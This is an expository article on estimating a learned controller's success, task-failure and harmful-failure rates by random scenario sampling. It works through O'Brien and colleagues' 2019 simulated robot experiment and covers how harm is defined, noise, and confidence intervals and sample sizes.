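# Estimating the success and harmful-failure rates of a learned controller by random sampling of scenarios

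## What is measured and where the method came from

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that chooses a machine's actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until the machine behaves well in practice runs, but even the controller's makers struggle to tell from those numbers what it will do. A tester can instead estimate how well the controller works, and how often it does damage, by counting the outcomes of test runs. The tester stops the training so that the controller no longer changes, draws many situations at random from a defined range, runs the controller once in each, and records how each run ends. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version of this procedure that separates failures that cause harm from failures that only leave the job undone.

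### Scenarios and how likely they are

A scenario is one full setting of the conditions and the goal for a single attempt at a task. For a car parked by a network that steers and brakes, one scenario might be a gap 5.8 metres long on a wet street with a 3 percent slope, where the car must finish 20 centimetres from the kerb. The network corrects the steering many times during the attempt, but the attempt counts as one run with one outcome. The network does not have to observe everything that defines the scenario. For example, its cameras may miss the slope, even though the slope affects the parking.

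The scenario domain is the set of all scenarios the tester decides to consider. It is bounded when every variable has a lower and an upper limit, for example gaps from 5 to 8 metres and slopes from 0 to 10 percent. A gap of 4.9 metres lies outside that domain, so tests inside the domain, however many, give no direct evidence about what the car would do at that gap.

A probability distribution over the domain gives the likelihood of each part of it. The tester draws scenarios from the testing distribution, which is often uniform, so that every gap length between the limits is equally likely. The operating distribution describes the scenarios that the controller meets in use. It is rarely uniform, since a city street has more tight gaps than a suburban one. Suppose the car scrapes its neighbour only when the gap is shorter than 5.5 metres, and always does so then. Under uniform testing between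 5 and 8 metres, one attempt in six ends in a scrape. On a street where half the gaps are that short, one in two does. The network is identical in both cases, so a failure rate depends on the distribution as well as the controller and is incomplete unless both are given.

### Three outcomes and their rates

O'Brien and colleagues sort every run into one of three classes. In a success, the controller completes the task and causes no harm. In a task failure, it causes no harm but does not complete the task, as when the car gives up and returns control to the driver. In a harmful failure, it causes harm, whether or not it also completes the task. A run in which the car clips a bumper and then parks perfectly is therefore a harmful failure.

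The probabilities of these outcomes are the success rate, the task-failure rate and the harmful-failure rate. The 2019 names for them are "ML Dependability" (ML for machine learning), "Task Undependability" and "Harmful Undependability". To write them down, let $s(x)$ equal 1 if the run in scenario $x$ is a success and 0 otherwise, and define $t(x)$ and $h(x)$ in the same way for task failure and harmful failure. For scenarios drawn from a distribution $P$,

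$$p_S = E_{x \sim P}[s(x)], \qquad p_T = E_{x \sim P}[t(x)], \qquad p_H = E_{x \sim P}[h(x)].$$

The expected value of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. Every run falls into exactly one class, so $s(x) + t(x) + h(x) = 1$ for every scenario, and therefore $p_S + p_T + p_H = 1$.

O'Brien and colleagues consider a fixed network that always responds in the same way to the same input, and they assume that the scenario includes every variable that affects the outcome. Repeating a scenario therefore always gives the same outcome, and the only randomness is in which scenario comes up. A harmful-failure rate of 1 percent can mean that the car parks safely almost everywhere but hits something every time in one particular kind of gap, so it does not imply that every attempt to park carries a 1 percent risk. A driver who regularly parks in such a gap would face a much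 higher risk.

The case for keeping three numbers shows up in a small invented comparison. Two parking controllers each go through the same 1,000 scenarios:

| Outcome | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 900 | 900 |
| Task failure | 95 | 5 |
| Harmful failure | 5 | 95 |

A and B both succeed 90 percent of the time, so the usual measure, the share of successes, gives no basis for choosing between them. But B hits something 19 times as often as A.

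A success rate can mislead if it counts completed tasks and ignores what happened along the way. In the simulation used by *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a study of obstacle avoidance, a collision does not end the run, so the tip of the robot arm can pass through a pillar and still reach its goal. The raw success rate stays near 100 percent even for a controller that collides in 80 percent of its runs. The same problem appears, to a lesser degree, in tests of robots that handle objects. In *SafeManip* (2026), between 29 and 42 percent of runs on the RoboCasa365 benchmark broke at least one safety rule, depending on the controller, and a persistent share of those runs had reached their goal. The 2019 definition of success avoids this particular problem because a run that causes harm can never count as a success.

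The harmful-failure rate is not enough on its own, because a car that never enters a gap in traffic will not hit anyone while doing so. *SafeStage* (2026) warns that a controller can keep the paper's violation rate low by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. The importance of this problem varies, and testers can check for it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) looked for safe failures in which the robot never touched anything, and found none in 70 of 81 combinations of controller and test suite, and at most 7.2 percent in the rest. The three-way scheme counts this kind of idleness in the task-failure rate, so readers can see it.

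Several benchmarks from 2026 use four classes where O'Brien and colleagues used three. *MANIGUARD* (2026) splits harmful runs into those that finished the task and those that did not. Both schemes define success and task failure the same way, and adding the rates of the two unsafe classes gives the harmful-failure rate. The extra class shows how many harmful runs also failed at the task. *SafeManip* found that robots in failed runs were roughly 1.7 to 7 times as likely as those in successful runs to break a rule each time a safety-relevant situation arose, which suggests that much of the harm comes from runs that were going wrong anyway. The three-class scheme still loses little for deciding whether a machine is fit to use, because harm matters whether or not the task was finished.

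### Estimating a rate by counting

These rates cannot be read off the network, and most tasks have infinitely many possible scenarios, so the tester cannot run them all and instead estimates the rates by the Monte Carlo method. The simplest form of the method is older than the computers that made it famous. *The Monte Carlo Method* (Eckhardt, 1987) reproduces the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of how he came to it. In 1946, Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness and wondered what the chances were of winning a game of Canfield. After spending much time on the combinatorics, he considered laying out the cards a hundred times and counting the wins instead. He took the idea to John von Neumann, who by March 1947 had outlined a version for the early electronic computer ENIAC, with neutrons in place of card games. Von Neumann estimated that following 100 neutrons through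 100 collisions each would take about five hours.

For a learned controller, one run in one random scenario takes the place of one game. If the tester draws $n$ scenarios independently from the distribution $P$ and $k_H$ of the runs end in harm, the estimate of the harmful-failure rate is

$$\hat{p}_H = \frac{k_H}{n},$$

and the other two rates follow in the same way from their own counts. Controller A's 5 harmful runs in 1,000 give an estimate of 0.5 percent. A second batch of 1,000 might well contain 3 such runs, or 8, and the fractions settle down only as the batches grow. O'Brien and colleagues write the success rate under test conditions as if it were equal to the fraction of successful tests. Strictly, the fraction is an estimate of the rate, and they leave confidence intervals for their predictions to future work.

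The method is convenient because its formula does not depend on the size of the network, how it was trained, or the number of scenario variables. It does require that the scenarios be drawn from the stated distribution. A tester who picks the hardest gaps will learn useful things about the car, but the share of scrapes in those tests is not an estimate of the share that drivers will see.

### The 2019 proposal

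The proposal came out of functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to prevent an accident, such as an automatic shutdown on a chemical process. Molly O'Brien, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, began the work during an internship at the certification firm exida. O'Brien's coauthors were William Goble of exida; Gregory Hager, O'Brien's supervisor at Johns Hopkins; and Julia Bukowski, a functional safety specialist at Villanova University. According to exida's *Who We Are*, reliability and safety experts founded the firm in 2000, and it helps companies comply with standards such as IEC 61508, for the functional safety of industrial systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars.

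The paper addresses the difficulty of applying software safety standards to neural networks. These standards ask developers to link each required behaviour to specific code, test every branch of the program, and have people review the code for mistakes. O'Brien (2022), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, a doctoral dissertation with the same title as the paper, argues that these techniques are difficult or impossible to apply to a neural network. The network's required behaviour is implicit in its training data, and inspecting its weights does not reveal where it will fail. Statistical testing does not require these techniques because it measures the network's behaviour from the outside.

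Sorting results by harm as well as by task had some precedent. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2018 work by Mullins and others on autonomous vehicles, which recorded mission success and safety success separately. They claimed as new their method for predicting the performance and safety of a trained network when the conditions of use differ from those of the test. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. They also added a safety function, external logic that prevents some of the harm found in testing.

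They presented the paper in New York on February 7, 2020, at a workshop on dependable and secure machine learning, part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The workshop's announcement gave the example of a self-driving car whose models come from a cold country and which then has to drive in a hot one, a situation much like the one the paper addresses. Shehory, Farchi and Barash (2020) published the revised version that November in *Engineering Dependable and Secure Machine Learning Systems*, as one of ten papers chosen from 16 submissions. Its status as a workshop paper and its reliance on one simulated task are reasons for caution about its numbers. O'Brien's dissertation reprints the material as its third chapter and then covers harder cases, including networks that detect pedestrians or classify skin lesions in images.

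### Dependability in the wider sense

The name "ML Dependability" invites confusion, because engineers already used the word for something broader. The standard reference is a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Its original definition of dependability is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". An alternative definition supplies a test: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Under this heading Avižienis and colleagues gather five attributes. For the parking car, they come to roughly this:

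- Availability is readiness for correct service: the parking function works when the driver presses the button.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service, so the function goes on working over months of use.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings.
- Integrity means that nobody and nothing has improperly altered the system.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

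The three rates cover only part of this list. They describe what happens once the controller starts a run, so a car whose parking computer fails to boot on cold mornings can still have an excellent success rate. They are also measured per run rather than per unit of time. Converting a harmful-failure rate of 0.5 percent into an expected five scrapes a year requires knowing that the car parks 1,000 times a year and assuming that those occasions follow the distribution from which the scenarios were sampled. O'Brien and colleagues state in a footnote that their term is distinct from the older one. Their term is closer to a narrower definition that Avižienis and colleagues quote from earlier literature, "the probability that a system will operate when needed", but O'Brien and colleagues also require that no harm be done.

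The alternative definition from 2004 also depends on what is acceptable. A measured success rate of 90 percent does not establish whether the car is good enough to sell. Someone has to set a limit, and the limit depends on how bad the failures are. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of the service, to catastrophic, where it is incomparably larger. They note that engineers generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level. The harmful-failure rate, by contrast, counts a scratched bumper and an injured cyclist equally, unless the tester splits harmful failures by severity and estimates a separate rate for each level.

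## The scenario domain and the three outcomes in a simulated robot task

The 2019 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues used one simulated robot, one moving obstacle and three scenario variables. It is small enough that a reader can follow how each choice in the set-up affects the three rates, often with simple arithmetic.

### The robot and its scenarios

The robot moves along a straight line between 0 and 50 inches from its base, and starts every run at 0. An obstacle crosses the scene from right to left at a constant speed. Its lower edge is 25 inches from the base, so the robot cannot touch it while less than 25 inches out. The robot must reach or pass a goal position on the line and must never touch the obstacle.

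A scenario consists of the obstacle's speed $v$, from 0 to 10 inches per second; the time $t$ at which it sets off, from 0 to 10 seconds; and the goal $y$, from 0 to 50 inches. The scenario domain is therefore a three-dimensional box. For the test, O'Brien and colleagues drew each variable uniformly between its limits.

Those limits affect the result. Half of the goals lie short of 25 inches, where the robot never has to enter the obstacle's path, and a goal of 0 inches requires no movement at all. These easy scenarios raise the success rate. If the goals had ranged only from 25 to 50 inches, the same network would have had about twice the harmful-failure rate, because every collision in the test happened with a goal in that range.

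A run lasts 100 simulated seconds. Each second, the network moves the robot 5 inches forward or 5 inches back. It has no option to stand still, but a backward move at 0 leaves the robot where it is, without penalty. The run continues after the robot reaches its goal, and only a collision ends it early.

The network receives four numbers each second: the positions of the obstacle and the robot, the obstacle's speed, and the goal. It has two layers of adjustable weights, with a step between them that replaces negative values by zero. O'Brien and colleagues trained it by Q-learning, a method in which the network estimates, for each possible move, how much reward is still to come. They set these rewards:

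| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot reaches the goal | +30 |
| The robot collides with the obstacle | −50 |
| A move toward the goal, before reaching it | +5 |
| A move away from the goal, before reaching it | −5 |
| A second spent clear of the obstacle's path, before it has passed | +2 |
| A second spent in the obstacle's path, before it has passed | −2 |

O'Brien and colleagues made the penalty for a collision larger than the reward for reaching the goal in order to put safety ahead of the task. But they deliberately let the robot earn more for a move toward the goal than it loses for a second in the obstacle's path, so that progress would outweigh a collision that was still only possible. By a rough count, a robot that drives straight to a 45-inch goal and then collides still gains about 20 points overall. The safer strategy of waiting for the obstacle to pass and then advancing earns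 at least 75.

The simulator classifies a finished run as a harmful failure if any collision occurred. A run without a collision is a success if the robot reached or passed its goal at any point in the 100 seconds, and a task failure otherwise.

### Where the failures lie

In 100,000 runs with the trained network, the robot succeeded in 90.35 percent, fell short of its goal in 4.18 percent (task failures) and hit the obstacle in 5.47 percent (harmful failures). With this many runs, the sampling error in each figure is only a fraction of a percentage point.

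The failures occurred in two parts of the domain. Task failures occurred only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or slower. Those speeds make up 8 percent of the domain, and about 52 percent of the runs there ended in task failure. Harmful failures occurred only when the goal was at 38.47 inches or beyond. Those goals make up 23 percent of the domain, and about 24 percent of the runs there ended in a collision. The overall success rate of 90.35 percent combines two very different areas. Every sampled run succeeded in the 71 percent of the domain outside both parts, but only about two-thirds succeeded in the remaining 29 percent.

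O'Brien and colleagues examined the robot's movements to find out why it failed. The network had learned to hold the robot back until the obstacle had passed and then drive it forward, often as far as it would go and well beyond the goal. This works when the obstacle is fast. At 0.80 inches per second or less, however, the obstacle covers at most 80 inches in a run, and a robot that waits for it can run out of time. Waiting was also unnecessary in these scenarios, because the robot can cross its entire 50-inch range in ten seconds and so had ample time to reach the goal before the obstacle arrived.

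The paper does not report how the task failures divide between near and far goals, but the geometry may explain why only about half of the slow runs failed. Half of the goals are short of 25 inches, and the robot can reach these without crossing the obstacle's path, however slowly the obstacle moves.

O'Brien and colleagues attribute both kinds of failure to timing. The network's four inputs do not include elapsed time, so it did not learn to act on how much of the run was left. Once the obstacle is moving, its position and speed give a rough estimate of elapsed time, since it always sets off within the first ten seconds. But the experiment adds random errors to the inputs, typically about 0.1 inches per second for the speed. That error is small for an obstacle moving at 5 inches per second but large for one moving at 0.4, so the estimate is least reliable at the low speeds where the task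 failures occur. O'Brien and colleagues expect that a time input would let the network learn better strategies, though they did not train such a network.

The collisions came from a poor trade-off between advancing and keeping clear. In most of those scenarios the robot had enough time to avoid the obstacle and still reach the goal, but it approached at the wrong moment. The robot starts at 0 and moves in steps of 5 inches, so goals of 36 and 39 inches are the same physical task, since both require it to reach 40. Yet no run with a goal of 36 inches ended in a collision. The boundary at 38.47 inches must therefore come from how the network responds to the goal number it receives. In a later retest, O'Brien and colleagues lowered only the goal number, which removed nearly all the collisions.

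### Who defines harm

In this experiment, harm means only contact with the obstacle, so a run in which the robot clears it by an inch counts as a success. In their survey of methods for finding failures in safety-critical systems, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of a specification of the desired behaviour. Whoever writes the specification therefore decides what a failure rate measures, and two testers with different specifications can correctly report different rates for the same controller.

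Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, point out that risky situations differ between applications, and that engineers typically define them through a safety analysis of the particular machine. A power shortage may be a risky situation for an industrial robot, for example, while the paper defines risk for its own wheeled robot by the distance to the nearest obstacle. *SafeVLA-Bench* requires that the threshold for each safety rule come from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark, and never from the behaviour of the controllers under test. Its limit of 200 newtons on contact force, for example, draws on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. Without this requirement, a tester could set the limit after seeing the forces and make almost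 any robot look safe.

Near misses are the hardest cases to classify. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort the runs of present-day robots into the same three outcomes as O'Brien and colleagues, but they define harm much more broadly. Their robots are arms controlled directly by general-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra. Carrying an open cup of milk over a power strip counts as harm even if nothing spills, and so does carrying a knife over someone's hand. They considered labelling actual and potential harm separately but decided against it, because reviewers would have to judge how close each run came to real damage and would do so inconsistently. In 276 simulated runs without added safeguards, GPT-6 Astra had a harm rate of 11.23 percent and a safe-success rate of 78.99 percent. The remaining runs, just under 10 percent, were safe but incomplete. The harm rate is not comparable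 with the 5.47 percent from 2019, partly because the tasks differ and partly because some of the 2019 successes might well have counted as harmful under the broader definition.

The definition of success can vary just as much. Nearly a third of the simulated tasks in *LEASH* begin with an instruction that the robot should not carry out, such as putting a phone into water, and a timely refusal counts as a safe success. Under the 2019 rule, the same refusal would be a task failure at best, because the robot did not do what the tester asked.

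### Completed tasks that end in harm

The 2019 rule puts harm first, so a run can be a harmful failure even if the robot reaches its goal. For example, a robot that reaches a 30-inch goal in six seconds is then standing in the obstacle's path. The run lasts the full 100 seconds, so the robot still has to get out of the way, and if it does not, the run is a harmful failure. If the simulator had stopped each run when the robot reached its goal, the same behaviour would have counted as a success.

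One reason to check for harm first is that finishing the task does not undo the damage. Runs that finish the task but cause harm are also common. In *SafeStage*, 23.90 percent of all runs completed the task while breaking the safety requirement. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, between 38 and 56 percent of the successful runs on a set of kitchen tasks broke at least one safety rule, depending on the controller. Some of those rules cover small events, such as nudging a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres, so breaking a rule does not always mean the run was dangerous. Still, whether a tester checks first for harm or for task completion can change how a large share of the runs are classified.

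A tester also has to determine what happened in each run. This is easy in the 2019 simulation because the program has the exact positions of the robot and the obstacle. It is harder when robots handle objects. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated runs that were flagged as successes and found that 238 of 500 had failed on a transfer task and 159 of 500 on an insertion task. Such errors bias the estimated rates, and running more tests does not remove the bias. Zhu and colleagues use automatic checks only as a reference, and a person reviews every run and decides the final label. This catches hazards that nobody wrote a rule for, but reviewing 100,000 runs would be a great deal of work.

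### Severity

All 5,470 collisions in the robot experiment count equally, although an obstacle moving at 10 inches per second has a hundred times the kinetic energy it has at 1 inch per second. Since speed is one of the scenario variables, a tester could at least count the fast and slow collisions separately.

*SafeVLA-Bench* goes further and gives each violation a score between 0 and 1. For contact force, the score rises in a straight line from 0 at the 200-newton limit to 1 at 400 newtons and stays at 1 above that:

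$$d = \min\left(1, \frac{\max(0, F - 200)}{200}\right).$$

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, while a yes-or-no label would be the same for both. A run's score is that of its worst violation, and the Violation Severity Index is the average score over all runs, including safe ones. Ranking controllers by this index gives a different order from ranking them by how often they succeed unsafely. Each upper anchor is set by a rule of thumb, usually twice the limit, and equal scores on different rules do not mean equal harm.

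Dong and colleagues use levels of risk instead. Their wheeled robot is at negligible risk when it is more than 3 metres from any obstacle, at higher levels as it gets closer, and at the worst level after a crash. From sampled runs, they estimate how often the robot passes from each level to the others. This method uses information from runs that nearly ended in a crash, which the three-way rule counts as ordinary successes. But it requires a record of the whole run, and someone still has to choose the boundaries between levels.

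### The time limit

The task-failure rate depends on the 100-second limit as well as on the network. If the network behaved the same way but had 200 seconds, an obstacle moving at 0.40 inches per second would cover roughly the distance that one moving at 0.80 covers in the actual test. The band of speeds with task failures would therefore shrink to about half its width, and the task-failure rate would fall from about 4 percent to about 2 percent. With a limit of 50 seconds, the rate would rise to about 8 percent. These figures are rough, since some runs given more time might end in collisions instead of successes. A longer limit would not help when the obstacle's speed is 0, because a robot waiting for it to pass would wait forever.

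Testers of robots generally have to make this choice. *ManipScope* (2026) includes runs that time out in the denominator of its success rate, so they lower the rate as other failures do. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a test method for robots that pick up and place objects, treats a timeout as poor performance but has zero tolerance for collisions. A generous time limit also lets a robot make repeated attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a 90 percent success rate with retries is not the same as 90 percent at the first attempt. The limit should therefore come from the job. If a conveyor belt brings a new part every 20 seconds, a run that takes 90 seconds should count as a failure.

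A longer run can also mean more exposure to danger. The 2019 task has a single obstacle, and once it has passed, the robot can no longer hit anything. But in a workshop where people keep walking by, each additional minute brings another chance of harm, so a longer run would tend to raise the harmful-failure rate while lowering the task-failure rate.

### Fully and partially observed domains

O'Brien and colleagues call a domain fully observed if it includes every variable in the environment and the machine that affects the outcome, and partially observed if it includes only some of them. The terms refer to what the tester records, so the obstacle's start time counts as observed even though the network never receives it.

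The 2019 derivation applies only to a fully observed domain, because it assumes one fixed outcome per scenario. In a partially observed domain, the same recorded scenario can end well one time and badly another because something unrecorded was different. O'Brien and colleagues place images and speech in this category. Many different pictures fit the description "a tree in the rain", and a network may recognise the tree in some and miss it in others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a constrained industrial setting may be fully observed, but that an open, changing environment cannot be assumed to be. The pedestrian detector in O'Brien's 2022 dissertation has a partially observed domain.

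In a partially observed domain, $h(x)$, which was 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, becomes the probability of harm in scenario $x$. If $h(x) = 0.3$, a user who meets this scenario repeatedly will suffer harm in about 30 percent of attempts, provided that the unrecorded conditions vary in use as they did in the test. The harmful-failure rate is still the average of $h(x)$ over the scenarios.

### Random noise in the robot experiment

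O'Brien and colleagues describe the robot's domain as fully observed, but they add random noise to the network's inputs to imitate imperfect sensors. The noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the obstacle's speed, 0.1 for its start time and 0.5 for the goal. (Since the start time is not an input, its noise presumably enters through the obstacle's reported position.) The noise can change what the robot does, and it is not among the three scenario variables. The same scenario can therefore have different outcomes on different runs, whereas the derivation assumes that its outcome is always the same.

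Scenarios near a boundary are the most sensitive to noise. Suppose that the network caused a collision whenever the goal it received was above 39.5 inches, and that the noise stayed constant throughout each run. The noise would then cause a collision in about 16 percent of runs with a true goal of 39 inches, but in almost none with a true goal of 36 inches.

The overall estimates remain valid if each run draws fresh noise. To see why, let $z$ stand for all the noise in a run, and let $h(x, z)$ equal 1 if scenario $x$ with noise $z$ ends in harm and 0 otherwise. The harmful-failure rate is then an average over both:

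$$p_H = E_x\big[E_z[h(x, z)]\big].$$

Each run independently draws a random scenario and fresh noise, and ends in harm with probability $p_H$. The fraction of harmful runs therefore estimates $p_H$ just as it did without noise, because the noise is one more part of the random draw. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* treats disturbances the same way when it describes how to estimate the probability of failure using a model of how likely different sequences of disturbances are.

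O'Brien and colleagues do not state whether they redraw the noise every second or once per run, but either would work. The estimate would be unreliable if a programming error restarted the random number generator in the same state before every run. All 100,000 runs would then share one sequence of noise, and the result would describe the robot only under that sequence. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same distinction for software tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. If the outcomes are independent and come from a single distribution, the test is merely random and can be analyzed statistically. The outcomes are not independent if something carries over from one run to the next, and the remedy is to return the system to exactly the same state before each run.

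The 2019 data are not enough to determine how much of the failure is due to noise, because the test runs each scenario only once. A collision rate of 24 percent among the far goals could mean that about a quarter of those scenarios always end in a collision, or that every one of them does so about a quarter of the time. The truth probably lies between the two. The difference matters to someone who uses the robot for one fixed job, because in the first case the robot would either always or never collide on that job, and in the second it would collide on about a quarter of its runs. A tester can find out by running a few hundred of the same scenarios many times, with new noise each time.

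Identical inputs to a robot simulator can produce a pass on one run and a fail on another, even when nobody adds noise. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) list rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which a computer handles simultaneous events, and delays in messages between software components as possible causes. They cite earlier work on automated driving that found unstable results in as many as 74 percent of the tests in some configurations. Few realistic simulators therefore meet the assumption that each scenario has only one outcome, but the overall rates do not depend on it.

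The amount of noise affects the rates, so a report of them should state it. When Dong and colleagues raised the sensor noise on their wheeled robot in steps, from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2.0, safety and mission success both declined. *ROBOGATE* makes the noise level a scenario variable, with an uncertainty of 0 to 0.04 radians in the robot's joint positions. Its tests can therefore show how failures depend on the noise, while the 2019 experiment gives results for only one level.

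### One trained network

All three rates apply only to the network that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Q-learning normally starts from random weights and tries random moves during training, so a second run with the same rewards could produce a network that times its approach correctly, or one that also collides at nearer goals. The rates also depend on when training stops. Dong and colleagues measured their robot's properties during its first 300 training episodes. Early on, the robot moved cautiously and seldom crashed, but it failed to reach its goal. Most of the measures then fluctuated before they settled. A tester who had saved the controller early would have found few harmful failures and many task failures.

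The 100,000 runs therefore provide a lot of evidence about one network but very little about the training method, because they test only one network that the method produced. To judge the method, a tester would have to train several networks from different random starts, test each one, and report how much their rates differ.

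## How many samples are needed

The number of runs a test needs depends mainly on how rare the failure is and how precisely the tester has to know its rate. O'Brien and colleagues ran their simulated robot 100,000 times. That was plenty for failures that happen in one run out of twenty, but it would reveal very little about a failure that happens once in a million runs.

### The standard error of a rate

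Let $p$ be a controller's true harmful-failure rate under the testing distribution. If the tester draws $N$ scenarios independently from that one distribution, every run has the same probability $p$ of ending in harm, whatever happened in the other runs. The number of harmful runs, $K$, then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K = k) = \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

Score a run 1 if it ends in harm and 0 if it does not. The score has mean $p$, and because 0 and 1 are their own squares, its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of independent runs add up, so $K$ has variance $Np(1-p)$. Dividing $K$ by $N$ to get the estimated rate divides the variance by $N^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/N$. The standard error is the square root of this:

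$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The standard error measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate $p$. When the test produces many failures and many successes, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ in about 95 percent of repeated tests. The tester does not know $p$, so they use the observed fraction to calculate the standard error.

For the robot's collisions, $p$ is about 0.0547 and $N$ is 100,000, so the standard error is 0.072 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5.47 percent plus or minus 0.14 points, or 5.33 to 5.61 percent. With 1,000 runs, the margin would have been ten times as wide, at 1.4 points. The margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

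The formula fails if the runs are not independent. Suppose a tester makes 100,000 parking attempts on only 1,000 simulated streets, 100 on each, and all the attempts on any one street end the same way. The test then has only 1,000 independent results, so the true margin is about ten times what the formula gives for 100,000 runs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for testing controllers whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect, avoids this by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state and new noise for every run.

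### The number of scenario variables

The formula has no term for the number of scenario variables. Each run is scored 0 or 1 however many variables define the scenario, so the variance of the score is at most 1/4. A test with 300 variables therefore needs no more runs than a test with three to reach the same margin of error at the same failure rate.

The main advantage of random sampling over a grid is that the number of runs needed to estimate the overall rate to a given precision doesn't grow with the number of variables. A grid with ten values of every variable takes 1,000 runs for the robot's three variables and ten billion for a machine with ten. But this advantage applies only to the overall rate. A tester who also wants a separate rate for each part of the domain needs enough runs in every part, and the number of parts grows with the number of variables.

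### Intervals for rates near 0 and 1

The margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which is poor when failures are few. Suppose the true harmful-failure rate is 1 percent and the tester makes 100 runs. The probability that none of them ends in harm is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent. In that case, the observed fraction and the estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0 and excludes the true rate. A supposed 95 percent interval therefore misses the true rate more than a third of the time. The same problem occurs when estimating rates near 100 percent, because every run may have the outcome being counted.

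The 2025 position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* advises against such intervals for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) For rare failures, however, the number of failures matters more than the number of runs. At a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, even a test with 1,000 runs has a 37 percent chance of producing no failures.

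The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, avoids the approximation by working with the binomial distribution directly. After $k$ failures in $N$ runs, its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which a result of $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5 percent. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more would have that probability:

$$P(K \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025, \qquad P(K \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025.$$

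When $k$ is 0 the lower limit is 0, and when $k$ is $N$ the upper limit is 1.

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed fraction. It contains every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed fraction $\hat p$. With $z = 1.96$, solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/N}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}\right).$$

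The three methods agree for the robot but differ when there are few failures. The table's second row uses the five harmful runs of controller A from the invented parking comparison.

| Harmful runs | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 16.1% | 0 to 16.8% |
| 5 of 1,000 | 0.06 to 0.94% | 0.21 to 1.17% | 0.16 to 1.16% |
| 5,470 of 100,000 | 5.33 to 5.61% | 5.33 to 5.61% | 5.33 to 5.61% |

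The Clopper-Pearson interval covers the true rate in at least 95 percent of repeated tests, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval does so on average over all possible rates, but falls short for some of them. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, therefore class Wilson as unsound and recommend Clopper-Pearson. They note that even a corrected version of Wilson can fall short when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. Wilson is adequate for an ordinary success rate such as 60 percent, but Clopper-Pearson is safer for a claim that harm is rare, because Wilson is least reliable for rates that close to 0.

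### Three rates at once

A 95 percent interval misses in up to 5 percent of tests. If a tester reports such an interval for each of the three rates, the chance that at least one of them is wrong can be as high as 15 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error equally among the intervals, so that each has a confidence level of 98.33 percent. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.39, and the robot's rates become:

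- success, 90.35 percent plus or minus 0.22 points
- task failure, 4.18 percent plus or minus 0.15 points
- harmful failure, 5.47 percent plus or minus 0.17 points

In at least 95 percent of repeated tests, all three intervals are right together.

An alternative is to treat the three counts as one draw from a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. The rates add up to 1, so only two can vary freely, and for large counts the 95 percent region for those two is an ellipse. The intervals this region gives for the individual rates extend 2.45 standard errors on either side, slightly more than Bonferroni's, but the same 95 percent guarantee also covers every weighted sum of the rates. A buyer who weights each harmful failure 50 times as heavily as a task failure could calculate an interval for the weighted sum, then change the 50 to 200 after seeing the results,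 and the guarantee would still hold.

### Fixing the number of runs in advance

Before the test there is no observed fraction to put into the standard error. A tester can instead use a bound that holds for every true rate. In 1959 Okamoto proved that with $N$ independent runs, the probability of overestimating the rate by $e$ or more is at most $\exp(-2Ne^2)$. The same limit applies to underestimates, so the chance of an error of $e$ or more in either direction is at most $2\exp(-2Ne^2)$. Setting this equal to an acceptable chance $d$ and solving for $N$ gives

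$$N = \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2e^2}.$$

For an error of one percentage point ($e = 0.01$) and a 5 percent chance of exceeding it ($d = 0.05$), the bound requires 18,445 runs.

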